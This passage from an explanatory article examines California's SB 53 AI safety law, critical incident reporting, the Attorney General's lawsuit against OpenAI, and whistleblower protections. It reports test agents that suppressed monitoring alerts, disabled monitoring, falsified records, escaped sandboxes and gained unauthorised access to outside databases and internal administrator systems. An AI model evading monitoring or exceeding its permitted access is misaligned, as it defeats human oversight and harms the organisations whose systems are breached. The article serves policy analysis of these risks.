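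| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable, because some agents falsified records and the test was about hacking |

Only the fourth kind can give a warning before any harm occurs, but it is also the hardest to apply. A developer has to decide whether its model was being deceptive or just pursuing its task in an unexpected way, and then whether the behaviour revealed a "materially increased" risk. Two honest companies could easily reach different conclusions from the same logs.

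A later discovery at OpenAI may fit this description better. According to Boone, the company reported in early October that agents its staff were using had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because this happened during internal use, OpenAI could not easily dismiss it as the product of a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If OpenAI also reported it to the state as a critical safety incident, the public would not know, because those reports are confidential.

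State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the narrow law was a mistake and that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The company had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Ziosi and her co-authors also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

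There is a case for a high reporting threshold, because test agents often do things their developers did not intend, and an office that received a report on each one might miss the serious ones. But an attack on another company's servers is easy to tell apart from a failed experiment. California could require a report whenever a model gets unauthorised access to an outside system, even if no one is hurt.

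The EU already comes closer to this, as its guidance on serious incidents includes cybersecurity breaches. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cautions that neither the European Commission's guidelines nor the Code of Practice binds companies or courts, although together they are the most authoritative reading of the Act until a court rules.

California's Office of Emergency Services must give members of the public, as well as developers, a way to report critical safety incidents, according to the text in AGORA. Hugging Face could have used this public channel. However, the office must review developers' reports but is not required to review those from the public, and a member of the public will rarely know enough to show that an incident qualifies.

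### What the state's investigation found

Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need SB 53's definition to investigate. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. His office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

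Fifteen states also formed a coalition to demand transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

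California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

Many of the 80 may have been minor, and the total alone does not show how dangerous they were. But the complaint describes some serious cases, alleging that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Agents also obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

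The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. If the state proves this, the case will show that a company's private records can contradict a public safety claim that outsiders could not test.

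The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their models entered real systems during tests, which partly supports that last point but does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI withheld information.

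Outsiders can't yet judge who is right about the subpoenas, because they haven't seen everything OpenAI handed over. OpenAI did not withhold everything, since it gave the state the damaging figure of more than 80. In a lawsuit, the state can ask the court to order more disclosure, and some of the evidence may become public.

### Who can take a developer to court

Bonta based the lawsuit on two older California laws, according to the complaint's heading. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. SB 53 allows a suit under these laws because its duties add to those under other laws.

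The older laws offer different remedies from SB 53, which provides only for civil penalties when a developer breaks its disclosure rules. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so it would take 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. The court orders Bonta has requested could matter much more. They would make OpenAI change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations.

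Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project can send him its analysis but cannot take OpenAI to court under that law if he decides not to act. This protects developers from large numbers of weak lawsuits, but it also means a judge may never rule on a well-documented public complaint, especially when the attorney general has a bigger case against the same company.

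### Employees who report problems

An employee may know that a test went badly or that a sandbox has a flaw long before a regulator does. SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees for reporting such problems, or from using contracts to silence them. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection.

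The strongest protections apply only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

Suppose two people at Alder, the imaginary developer of the Heron model, notice that test agents can reach the internet. One manages the safety of the tests, and the other maintains the billing software and happened to see odd network traffic. Both believe the agents could cause a disaster. SB 53 protects the safety manager if they warn the attorney general, but it probably doesn't protect the billing engineer for doing the same.

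The engineer still has some protection. SB 53 preserves an older section of California's labour code under which other employees can report violations of the law, including violations of SB 53. If Alder had promised in its framework to keep test agents off the internet, it might be breaking SB 53, and the engineer could report that. If it had made no such promise, the danger might not count as a violation.

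Job role is a poor basis for deciding which employees to protect against being fired for whistleblowing, because employees are in the best position to notice problems outside their own jobs. Covering a narrower group does make sense for some other requirements, such as yearly written notices about whistleblower rights.

Under SB 53, covered employees may take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The law itself does not protect them if they tell a journalist, or if they tell an outside evaluator that the developer has hidden a test result.

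For those who qualify, the protections are fairly strong:

- A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person every month on its investigation.
- Its officers and directors must see the reports at least every quarter, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses.
- An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can make the developer pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.
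- If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

Employees may also be able to report dangers that developers do not have to report. Under the whistleblower rules, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to property damage, but the developer has to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. A covered employee can also warn about a catastrophic risk before it causes any harm. Someone on OpenAI's safety staff who had feared a billion-dollar cyberattack from a badly sealed sandbox could have had a good claim to protection in June, even though OpenAI did not have to report the attack that followed.

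Employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about these reports each year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Readers may learn how many people raised concerns but not which companies they worked for.
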